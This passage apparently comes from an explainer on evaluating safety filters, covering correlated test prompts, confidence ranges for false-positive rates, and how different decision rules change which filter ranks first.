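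The calculation also assumes that the 400 prompts are independent. If they were variations on 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.2 between results on prompts from the same template, they would be equivalent to only about 83 independent prompts, and B's lower bound would fall to 51%.

The false-positive limit requires a much larger sample. A filter that flags 4 of 400 harmless prompts could have a true rate between 0.4% and 2.5%. If it flags 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

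Different rules would change the order, even with the same results:

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Floor of 85%, lower bound on the worst family | B, A |
| No floor, lower bound on the worst family | B, C, A |
| Floor of 95%, lower bound on the worst family | A only |
| Floor of 85%, mean of unseen families | A and B tie |
| Floor of 85%, average of the familiar score and the unseen mean | A, B |

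A floor of 95% might suit a service that expects mostly familiar attacks and has other defences against new ones. An operator could also combine the familiar score and the lower bound in a weighted average. A would then score higher than B if the familiar score had more than 82% of the weight. Because the choice of floor or weights can decide the winner, the operator has to set both before seeing any scores.
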